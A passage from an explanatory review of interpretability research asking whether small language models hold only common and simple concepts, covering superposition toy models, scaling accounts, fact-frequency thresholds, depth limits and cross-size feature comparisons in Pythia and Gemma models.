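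These results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' theory of atoms, in which "blue square" is the kind of mixture that appears when a dictionary is too small or uses too few active features. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 features, but the average number active per token stayed between 35 and 44, so under the theory mixtures could survive. In Gemini, related features became more distinct as both dictionary size and the number of active features rose. Among features for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072.

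This reply has its own weakness, because Peng and colleagues show that features in small dictionaries are mixtures by using the largest dictionary's features as stand-ins for atoms, which assumes that those features are undivided. A still larger dictionary might divide them again. Allowing more active features may also make dictionaries less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80 in GPT-2 dictionaries of a fixed size, the share of unstable features rose from 5.3% to 11.8%, and Paulo and Belrose found a similar effect in Pythia. If there is a correct number of active features, nobody yet has a reliable way to find it for a real language model.

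Researchers could narrow the disagreement by training large dictionaries on GPT-2 with several different numbers of active features, then checking whether features such as Einstein still break down into the same components and whether the broad features return. Until then, comparisons between language models need a baseline from repeated runs on one model. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemini, trained on the same data, differ in almost half their features, so a difference of that size between a small model and a large one would not by itself show that the models represent different concepts.

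## Why a small model may hold only common and simple concepts

Even an ideal dictionary has no feature for a concept that the language model does not represent. A small model may have too few dimensions and neurons to represent rare concepts, and a shallow model may have too few layers to compute abstract concepts. Most small models are both narrow and shallow, but different evidence supports the arguments about width and depth.

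### Sharing a narrow layer

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues forces many concepts through a narrow layer. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per concept. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents concept i. Training minimizes the average of

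L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. In a language model, importance would roughly correspond to how much a concept improves the prediction when it is present.

Training can give a concept its own dimension, store it in superposition with others, or drop it by shrinking its vector to almost zero. When concepts are present most of the time, the network keeps only the most important ones, one per dimension. As concepts appear less often, it stores more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions.

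The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. Suppose each concept is present with probability q = 1 − S, and ignore the bias. The network can keep only the more important concept, with W = (1, 0), or store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). If it stores both and only one is present, the ReLU recovers that one exactly. If both are present, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, so the losses are

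keeping only the first concept: q I₂ / 3

keeping both: q² (I₁ + I₂) / 6

Suppose the second concept is a tenth as important as the first. If each is present on half of the inputs, dropping the second gives a loss of 0.017 and keeping both in superposition gives 0.046. If each is present on 5% of inputs, the losses are 0.0017 and 0.0005, so superposition is better. The two losses are equal when each concept is present on about 18% of inputs.

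This calculation gives both concepts the same frequency. With different frequencies q₁ and q₂, the losses become q₂I₂/3 and q₁q₂(I₁ + I₂)/6. Both are proportional to q₂, so the second concept's frequency doesn't affect which loss is lower. A rare concept brings little benefit, but it also rarely interferes, and here the two effects cancel. Rarity alone is not enough to make a network drop a concept.

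Rarity alone can make a network drop a concept if other concepts have to move to make room for it. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important concepts in two dimensions. When each was present 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one concept rarer, the others moved towards it, and eventually the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. In a pentagon, the four common concepts interfere with each other even when the rare one is absent. The rarer that concept becomes, the less the benefit of storing it makes up for this interference.

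A wider layer needs to drop fewer concepts. When equally important concepts far outnumbered the dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of concepts the network learned. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to the toy model and distinguishes partial representation, where concepts overlap but the network still drops some, from full representation, where it keeps them all. Which one occurs depends on the data and the layer's width.

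### Why next-token training favours mixtures

A language model's training loss differs from the toy model's squared error, and this affects what happens to concepts that don't fit. In the earlier example with four equally common situations, a single neuron lowered the loss more by serving two of them than by serving one.

This follows from a general rule. If each situation has its own next token and the neuron's on-off state is all the model has to go on, the neuron lowers the loss by

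−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

where r is the share of tokens on which it fires. This is the entropy of the neuron's state, and it is largest when the neuron fires half the time. A neuron reserved for a concept on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by only 0.008, about 1% of the maximum. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for many rare concepts over one that is reserved for any of them.

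Squared error doesn't favour mixing concepts in this way. In the same example, both arrangements have an error of exactly ½. Bricken and colleagues point out that squared error can even favour a neuron with a single meaning when some concepts matter more than others. They train their dictionaries with squared error, so this training favours mixing concepts less than the language model's training does.

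This kind of mixing differs from superposition. Concepts in superposition have different directions, so a dictionary can in principle separate them. But if a model responds identically to two situations, no dictionary, however large, can distinguish them. A small model might then have one coarse concept where a larger one has several precise ones.

The one-neuron example is extreme, however. Ordinary neurons take graded values, and the pattern across all 512 neurons of the one-layer model carries far more information than any one of them. The dictionary for that model has separate features for Arabic and Hebrew, although single neurons mix languages. The calculation does explain why training doesn't push a model towards one clean neuron per concept, even when the model has no room for more.

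### Learning in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an account of what a larger model adds. The account assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. It also assumes that a model either has or lacks each quantum, and that training adds the most useful ones first.

Suppose the kth most used quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and that each one lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. A model with the first n quanta still pays for all the others. Their combined frequency is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and

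L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^−α

where L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid. The rarest quantum the model has learned then has a frequency proportional to N^−(α+1). For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083. If the account is right, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 17% lower and includes quanta about 12 times rarer. A modest improvement in average loss can therefore hide a large change in which rare concepts the model knows.

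The researchers first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an even or odd number of ones. Puzzle frequencies followed a power law. Networks with 10 to 500 neurons learned the puzzles roughly from most to least frequent. Networks below a rough minimum size, which differed by puzzle, failed to solve a given puzzle, but the average loss fell smoothly as network size increased.

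On most tokens of real text, Pythia's loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, which would produce such curves. But knowledge that improves gradually would produce them too, so these results don't show that language models learn in discrete pieces.

Frequency may also not be the only factor that determines the order in which a model learns concepts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with further training, and proposes an alternative in which models learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A common concept built from several others could therefore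 appear later than a rarer but simpler one.

The amount of training text also limits what a model can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a version of the quantization model in which the number of learned skills depends on both parameters and unique data, because repeating text adds no new rare skills. A small model trained on little text could therefore lack a concept because it has too few parameters or because it saw too little unique text.

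### Rare concepts with more noise

The quantization model treats a concept as either present or absent, but superposition also allows a network to represent a concept imperfectly. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a version of the toy model in which concepts had different frequencies but equal importance. They found two regimes. In weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent concepts, and the loss comes from the missing ones, much as in the quantization model. In strong superposition, it represents nearly all of them, and the loss comes from their overlaps.

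The squared overlap between directions packed into m dimensions is typically about 1/m. In strong superposition, doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions. On this account, a larger model represents much the same concepts as a smaller one, but with less interference.

The researchers could move the network from one regime to the other on the same data by changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights. Concept frequency alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a narrow network drops rare concepts.

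Liu and colleagues tested which regime applies to language models, using four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a concept and measured the overlaps between the directions that the models use to predict tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^−0.91. Both results fit strong superposition and are evidence against the simplest claim, that small language models just drop rare concepts.

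Tokens are a limited stand-in for concepts, though. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and most appear in text far more often than the Golden Gate Bridge does. A model could have a direction for every token and still have none for millions of rarer concepts.

Even in strong superposition, frequent concepts overlap less with others. In the toy model, about m²/2 frequent concepts had small overlaps, where m is the number of dimensions, and the rest overlapped more. The one-layer transformer has a 128-dimensional residual stream, so the same formula gives about 8,000 well-separated directions. The size of the model's token tables, at 128 numbers per token, implies a vocabulary of around 50,000. If the toy result carries over, many rare tokens, and presumably rarer concepts, have heavily overlapping directions in that model. A dictionary might miss such concepts because they are faint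 as well as rare.

### How often a fact must appear

Facts are easier to count than concepts, so they give the clearest measurements of how frequency and model size interact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The researchers counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence about it exactly.

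When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, but above 30% its accuracy began to rise steadily. With the share held fixed, accuracy jumped from near zero to over 60% once models passed a certain size.

Longer training helped little. In one run where biographies made up 20% of the text, each person appeared about 3,000 times during training, and the 70-million-parameter model still learned almost nothing about them. Whether it learned a fact depended on how often the fact appeared relative to everything else. The one-layer transformer was also trained for an unusually long time for its size, so this result makes it less likely that long training alone gave it rare concepts.

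Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by imagining a learner that spends its limited capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. If the loss on web text falls as M^−α with capacity M, one more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers the loss by an amount proportional to M^−(α+1). Spending it on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency f. The fact is therefore worth learning only above a threshold:

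f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

This has the same form as the frequency limit in the quantization model. On the web text studied, α was about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. At the measured rate, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

They also removed some people from the data so that each remaining person appeared more often, while keeping the model size and the overall share of biographies the same. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set, and its accuracy was still near zero when they kept 62.5% of the biographies, but it reached 40% when they kept 56%. The model had the capacity to store many of these facts, but it didn't learn them until they appeared often enough.

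Real facts follow the same general trend. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency and found that larger models in three open families answered questions about less popular subjects, although the rate of improvement varied between families. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of several sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

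Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were accurate. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(a log P + b log S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within a single model family. The formula implies that a smaller model can do as well as a larger one on a topic with enough literature. Smith and colleagues connect it to interference in superposition, but they acknowledge that the data don't single out that explanation.

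In a wider comparison of 93 open models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy on factual questions. Across seven levels of obscurity, the gain was only 7 points on the easiest, where small models already did well, 30 on the fourth, and 2 on the hardest. Part of this pattern comes from the test's design, because Li assigned questions to levels according to which of several increasingly capable models could answer them, and removed questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

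Newer models did not know significantly more than older models of the same size. This result depends less on how Li chose the levels, and it suggests that better training methods haven't removed the limit that size places on factual knowledge.

Tests of recall probably exaggerate how many concepts small models lack, because recalling a fact is harder than having a concept. A model may have a feature for a person's name without being able to recall where the person was born. There is also some evidence about representations themselves. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), models were more likely to represent a relation linearly, such as the one between a country and its capital, when its subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text. Dictionaries find only directions, so they could miss a concept that the model represents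 in some other way.

### Competition during training

The most direct evidence that small models lack rare features comes from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with small artificial tasks. In one task, 100 randomly chosen tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. In another, the tokens stood for numbers, and the model had to add them in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as on a clock. They kept half the examples for testing, so a model could not solve the tasks just by memorizing the other half.

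Larger models learned these tasks even when the tasks appeared less often in training. The researchers then looked for the internal features needed to solve them, such as the direction that encodes the hidden order. They located the features in models that had clearly learned a task, then measured to what extent the other models had them. Larger models, and models that had seen a task more often, contained more of these features. The researchers didn't use a sparse autoencoder, so dictionary size can't explain the difference. Depth can't explain most of it either, because all but the smallest model had 16 layers.

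In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, complexity matters as well as frequency. A network of width N learns several tasks, each of which depends on a number of directions. The best network keeps the N directions with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the direction contributes to that task.

For example, suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and the contributions of each task's directions are 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on. The common task's first three directions have utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, while the rare task's first has 0.15. A network of width 2 learns nothing about the rare task, and one of width 3 learns its first direction. If the rare task's total contribution is instead spread evenly over ten directions, each has a utility of about 0.025, so the network needs a width of 6 to learn any of them and 15 to learn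 them all. A complex task therefore needs a wider network than a simple one of the same frequency.

This version leaves out superposition, because it lets the network keep only as many directions as it has dimensions. It describes what the best network would keep. Huang and colleagues also studied how training produces such a network. They gave models the comparison task in bursts, with the same total number of examples but different gaps between bursts. Longer gaps led to worse results. Small models learned a little from each burst, but later updates from ordinary text undid it.

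Measurements of those updates support this explanation. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often happened to align with the direction that mattered for the task and disturbed it, whereas in a model with a billion parameters they were almost at right angles to it. A larger model can therefore keep what it learned from one rare example until the next one appears.

The researchers designed the simplified tasks so that even small networks could learn each one alone, and they suggest that showing a model a task more often may take fewer resources than making the model larger. The claim that small models hold only common concepts therefore applies to small models trained on broad text. A small model trained mainly on chemistry might well have features for rare compounds. The evidence from language models covers only two artificial tasks at moderate frequencies, and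 Huang and colleagues did not test very large models or ones trained for unusually long.

### What one layer cannot compute

Depth, as well as width, can limit which concepts a small model holds. Some common concepts take several steps to recognize. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, depends on two lookups in sequence, and a single layer has no general way to chain them.

Even a simple form of copying can require two layers. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Okoro" and later "Ada" again, and the model should predict "Okoro". In a one-layer model, an attention head at the second "Ada" can find the first one, but the vector there contains no information about the word that follows, and the vector for "Okoro" contains none about the word before it. With two layers, a head in the first layer can copy "Ada" into the vector for "Okoro", and a head in the second can then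 find a word preceded by "Ada". Researchers call a head that completes such patterns an induction head.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to perform this task in general. It also cites earlier experiments in which two-layer models learned the task but one-layer models had difficulty. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer has a similar limit in composing functions, such as finding a person's mother and then the mother's birthplace. That limit applies only when the functions have more inputs than the layer has parameters, and even then the model is sometimes right.

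These theorems constrain real models less than they seem to. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) reviews a related result that the number of heads times their dimension times the precision of their numbers must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A stream of 128 dimensions with 16-bit numbers gives a product of about 2,000, so the bound may not exclude anything for a passage of a few hundred tokens.

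The limits for deeper models are even weaker. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a model with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if a similar product is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n measures the size of the problem. For one layer and an n of a million, this bound is about 2.4, far below the product for any practical model.

The theorems also don't rule out every kind of lookup. The same review cites a proof by Strobl, Angluin and Frank that small one-layer transformers can evaluate a function if the text supplies its table of inputs and outputs. Whether one layer is enough depends on the exact task, and detecting an abstract concept doesn't always require several steps. For example, a one-layer model could detect sadness from words such as "alone" and "crying". Depth therefore doesn't explain why Bricken and colleagues found no clear emotion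 features, which may have been too rare for the model or the dictionary to learn.

More layers also don't necessarily mean more sequential steps of computation. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of large language models falls in inverse proportion to depth. They think this is probably because many similar layers reduce error by averaging, not because each layer builds on the last. If so, going from 24 layers to 48 may add few new abstract concepts. Going from one layer to two is different because it makes composition possible.

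The depth argument would be seriously weakened if a one-layer model had a feature that, like Claude's, tracked addition through a chain of newly defined functions. It would gain support if such features appeared when researchers added layers but not when they only added width.

### When the model and the dictionary both set a limit

A concept may be common enough for the language model to learn but too rare to get a feature in the dictionary, or the reverse. In Claude, the frequency a concept needed to get a feature was close to 1 divided by the number of alive features. The frequency a fact needs for a language model to learn it falls roughly as N^−1.15, where N is the model size. If concepts behave like facts, a concept gets a feature only when its frequency is above the higher of the two thresholds.

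If a language model represents only concepts above some frequency in its training data, enlarging the dictionary would reveal rarer concepts only until the dictionary reaches that frequency. After that, new features could only split old ones or fit noise. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet seems to be well short of that point, since it lacked features for many London boroughs that the model could name. The widest dictionaries for the one-layer model may have reached it, which would explain their many uninterpretable features, but those features might instead have needed more training data.

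The two thresholds are probably related. A rare concept may have a weak direction in a small model and a stronger one in a large model, and a stronger direction is easier for a dictionary to learn. A larger model could then gain features for rarer concepts even if the number of alive features stayed the same.

If strength matters little, though, a comparison using small dictionaries could miss a large difference between models. Two dictionaries of about 4,000 features would both contain mostly common concepts, even if the larger model had learned thousands of rare concepts that the smaller one had not.

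## Comparisons across model sizes within one family

Comparing models of different sizes that share a design and training text is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on model size. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained its Pythia models on the Pile, the same text collection that Bricken and colleagues used for the one-layer transformer. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

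Even within a family, more than one thing changes with size. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, while Pythia-160M has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so a difference in their results could come from width or depth. Google's Gemma 2 models are less closely matched, because the 9-billion-parameter model was trained on about four times as much text as the 2-billion-parameter one.

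### Single neurons in seven Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, published five months before the one-layer results, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons it takes to recognize a concept in models of different sizes. They chose more than 100 concepts in advance, including French text, Python code, parts of speech, and the occupation of a person named in the text. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from neuron activations whether the concept is present. They limited the probe to k neurons and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as one with 256, the model has a neuron that closely matches the concept.

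The team repeated this in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept, but the trend varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people took fewer neurons as models grew, while the number for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of plain text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

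Gurnee and colleagues attribute this mixture to two processes. The first is that larger models learn rarer features, as the quantization model of scaling predicts, which would explain why some facts get their own neuron only in large models. The second is splitting, where several specialized neurons replace one general neuron. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. The probe then needs several neurons to recognize capitals in general.

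Single neurons also matter less in larger models. Setting one French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the model's loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one raised the loss by only 0.2%, presumably because many others carry overlapping information.

A model can represent a concept without a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else tested. So a fact that gains its own neuron in a larger model is stored differently there, but a smaller model may hold the same fact in superposition.

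### The jump between 160 and 410 million parameters

A dictionary can find concepts in superposition, so it should give a better count of what each model represents. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a dictionary on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and checked which of the dictionary's features became active in the nine smaller Pythia models. Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the labelled concepts. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%, and models with at least 2.8 billion parameters activated more than 98%.

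Sawmya and colleagues suggest that storing these concepts requires a minimum capacity, and that smaller models use their parameters for frequent surface patterns instead. The study's design leaves room for another explanation, so the results don't establish that small models lack whole areas of knowledge.

The data were 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The researchers ran each question through the model with its answer options and kept only the activation vector for the final token. Their dictionary has 512 features, a tenth of the number of residual stream dimensions, and allows one active feature per question, so it can't separate several concepts in the same question. In effect, it sorts the questions into groups and gives each group a direction. In the trial runs used to choose this size, only 211 of the 512 features ever activated, or one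 for about every 120 questions.

The labels are also coarse. A language model described each feature from ten questions that activated it, then judged whether the description fitted ten others, half of which activated the feature. The team kept features that scored above 0.9, which allows at most one false alarm and no misses on the ten questions. They assigned a feature to a school subject if the embedding of its label was similar enough to that of the subject's name.

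This produced some loose matches. The three features for history are labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", none of which refers to a historical event or period. The first also counts towards economics, law, philosophy and business. A jump in the activity of the history features is therefore weak evidence of whether a model knows any history.

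### Alignment with the largest model

The dictionary accepts only vectors of 5,120 numbers in the coordinates of the 12-billion-parameter model. Smaller models have shorter vectors and their own coordinates, so Sawmya and colleagues had to convert them first. Let X_m be a table with one row per question, containing the activations of model m. They looked for the matrix W that minimizes

‖X_m W − X_12B‖

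on the condition that W preserves all lengths and angles. This is like turning a rigid shape until it fits another as closely as possible. If a smaller model arranges the questions differently, no rotation can make the two shapes coincide.

After the rotation, a feature fires on a question only if it has the highest score of all 512 features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the largest model represents a physics question as (1.0, 0.8) and a law question as (0.8, 1.0). Each feature fires once. If a smaller model's vectors for these questions are (1.3, 0.8) and (1.1, 1.0) after the best overall rotation, the first feature fires on both and the second never fires, so the second counts as missing. But the difference between the two vectors is (0.2, −0.2) in both models, so the smaller model separates physics from law just as well. Because only the highest score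 counts, a gradual improvement in alignment could also make many features start firing at once.

Sawmya and colleagues first checked the quality of the alignment with linear CKA, a measure of overall structure, which was above 0.90 for every model. For a stricter check, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of questions in each model and correlated the smaller model's values with the largest model's. This correlation was 0.34 for the 14-million-parameter model, rose sharply from 410 million parameters, and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion. The smaller models' question similarities therefore begin to match the largest model's at about the size where the features begin to fire.

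Rotation leaves angles unchanged, so the low correlations reflect a real difference between the models, not a poor fit. But a smaller model can still represent physics and law even if it arranges questions differently from a larger one. The final token also comes after the last answer option, and a small model might represent the subject on earlier tokens but not on that one.

Other results in the same study show that the dictionary can fail to detect concepts that the model probably still represents. The researchers applied it to earlier training checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. The share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. It is unlikely that the model lost so many concepts and regained them so quickly. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganized its representations,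 which would make the dictionary miss concepts that were still there.

A similar pattern appears across the layers of the finished model. Features for most subjects fire in the first three layers, almost stop firing in the middle, and fire again in the last. The middle layers must still carry the information in a form these features don't detect.

The features for business also fit poorly with a capacity threshold. Some were active in models with 14 and 31 million parameters, but their activity fluctuated at intermediate sizes and became stable only above a billion parameters. Chance alignment with the largest model would explain the fluctuation more easily than a capacity threshold would.

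A more direct test would be to train a separate dictionary on each model's own vectors. If the dictionary for Pythia-160M also had no feature for physics, the capacity explanation would be much stronger. However, models below the supposed threshold do contain some recognizable concepts. Pythia-70M has a French neuron, and Cunningham and colleagues found many interpretable features in its residual stream.

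### How to carry a dictionary to a larger model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a more flexible conversion, which can stretch and shrink directions as well as rotate them. They worked with pairs of neighbouring sizes and fitted the conversion on ordinary web text. For a smaller model A and a larger model B, they trained one map up and another down:

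x_B ≈ Q x_A + q

x_A ≈ P x_B + p

Training minimizes the squared error of both maps and penalizes them when a vector mapped up and back down, or down and back up, doesn't return to where it started.

With these maps, a dictionary for the smaller model can be rewritten as one for the larger. We map the larger model's activation down, apply the dictionary's encoder and decoder, and map the result back up. Substituting the two maps, and writing σ for the ReLU or another rule for choosing active features, gives

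f = σ(W_enc P x_B + W_enc p + b_enc)

x̂_B = Q W_dec f + Q b_dec + q

This is again an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with encoder matrix W_enc P and decoder matrix Q W_dec. The remaining terms are its biases. A feature with direction dᵢ in the smaller model has direction Q dᵢ in the larger one, and the dictionary can run without further training.

The transferred dictionary can only detect information that the map from the larger model to the smaller one preserves. Suppose model A has one dimension and model B has two, where P = (1, 0) maps from B down to A and Q = (1, 0.5) maps back up. The vector (2, 1) in model B maps down to 2 and back up to (2, 1), so nothing is lost. But if model B represents an extra concept along (0, 1), that direction maps down to 0 and no transferred feature can respond to it. The map down preserves at most 512 of the larger model's 768 dimensions for the Pythia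 pair, and at most 2,304 of 3,584 for the Gemma pair.

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran text through the early layers of one model, converted the activations, and finished the computation in the other model. They also converted a model's activations into the other model's space and back. The table gives the resulting prediction loss.

| Route | Pythia-70M and 160M | Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|
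| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.36 |
| Starts in smaller, finishes in larger | 3.99 | 3.28 |
| Starts in larger, finishes in smaller | 4.21 | 2.73 |
| Smaller model, up and back down | 3.62 | 2.53 |
| Larger model, down and back up | 3.29 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues take these results as support for a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share features despite their different sizes. The combined models predict text far better than guessing would, so the models' representations are similar enough for one to use the other's. But a combination that starts in the smaller model and finishes in the larger one predicts text less accurately than the smaller model alone. For Gemma, its perplexity is about 27, compared with 12 for the 2-billion-parameter model.

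The round-trip results look better but are weaker evidence. The maps are trained to undo each other, so the intermediate vector may carry information about the larger model's activations that the smaller model would never compute.

### The cost of the transfer and what it saves

Without further training, the transferred dictionaries reconstruct activations much worse than the originals. The dictionary for Gemma-2-2B leaves 0.21 of the variance unexplained in its own model and 0.42 in the 9-billion-parameter model. The figure rises from 0.17 to 0.52 for the Pythia pair and from 0.11 to 0.39 for two sizes of GPT-2. The effect on predictions varies more between model pairs. Replacing Gemma's activations with the reconstruction adds 0.50 to the loss in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger. For Pythia, the added loss rises from 0.36 to 2.16.

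Some of the extra unexplained variance comes from errors in the maps, and some comes from the dimensions that the map down discards. The total doesn't show how much each contributes, so it shouldn't be treated as the share of concepts that only the larger model has.

A transferred dictionary is also a useful starting point for training. For Pythia-160M, it reached an explained variance of about 0.9 with 30% to 50% less compute than a dictionary trained from random weights. This figure counts the small amount of compute used for the maps, but not the compute used to train the smaller model's dictionary. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the Pythia-70M dictionary and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the Pythia-160M one. Even saving half the larger figure would not offset the compute needed to train the smaller dictionary. The method therefore saves compute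 only for researchers who already have that dictionary or want both.

The head start is still evidence of shared features, because directions with no relevance to the larger model would have given little advantage. The features also moved less during training than those that started at random. This may be partly because the result of dictionary training depends on the starting weights.

### Which features transfer well

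Chen and colleagues then compared structural and semantic features. To tell them apart, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears", for example, could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest as semantic.

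Transfer was measured by multiplying a feature's strength on each token by its logit weight for the token that came next, then correlating the results for the original feature in the smaller model with those for the transferred feature in the larger one. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

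A few features with specialized roles also kept those roles after transfer. Two features in the smaller GPT-2 model mainly affect how confident its predictions are, and both still had the typical properties of such features after they were transferred.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the additional dimensions of a larger model may go mostly to increasingly specific semantic directions, while the structural core stays much the same. This fits the idea that larger models add rarer concepts, but the maps themselves might produce the same pattern. Like dictionary training, fitting the maps minimizes an average error over all tokens, which favours frequent directions, such as those for commas and other common structures, over rare ones. A map could transfer a rare concept poorly because it was fitted on few examples, even if both models represented the concept equally well.

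In a steering experiment on two Gemma models, researchers computed a direction for each of 20 European languages by subtracting one model's average activations on English text from its average activations on text in that language. They steered the model with each direction on 163 English prompts and counted the replies in the target language. They then transferred the directions to the other model and repeated the test.

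| Language | 2B, own direction | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction transferred from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

Greek is the most informative case. Each model has its own direction that makes it reply in Greek more than 80% of the time, so both have the concept, but the transferred direction almost never works. Failure to transfer is therefore poor evidence that a smaller model lacks a concept. Directions for languages that are more common in web text transferred better. The French result casts doubt on the comparison, because the 9-billion-parameter model's own direction worked far worse than the transferred one.

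### Matching dictionaries trained separately

Researchers can use a separate dictionary for each model, rather than transferring one, and match features that are active on the same tokens, as Bricken and colleagues did for two random seeds. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied this method to models of different sizes in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The dictionaries in each pair are the same size, with 32,768 features each for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and 16,384 each for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

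After matching features between two models, researchers compared how the feature directions were arranged. One measure, SVCCA, is computed by finding combinations of dimensions in the two models along which the matched features line up, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers found high similarity between middle layers.

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) examined the Gemma pair in more detail. The SVCCA score peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Early layers scored about 0.35, and randomly paired features scored below 0.04. Another measure tests whether features close together in one dictionary are also close together in the other. It was also highest in the middle layers, but reached only 0.22.

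Whether the middle layers are the most similar depends on the measure. Before any filtering, the average correlation in activity, which the matching relies on, was highest between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger, at 0.70. Both layers are near the end of their models.

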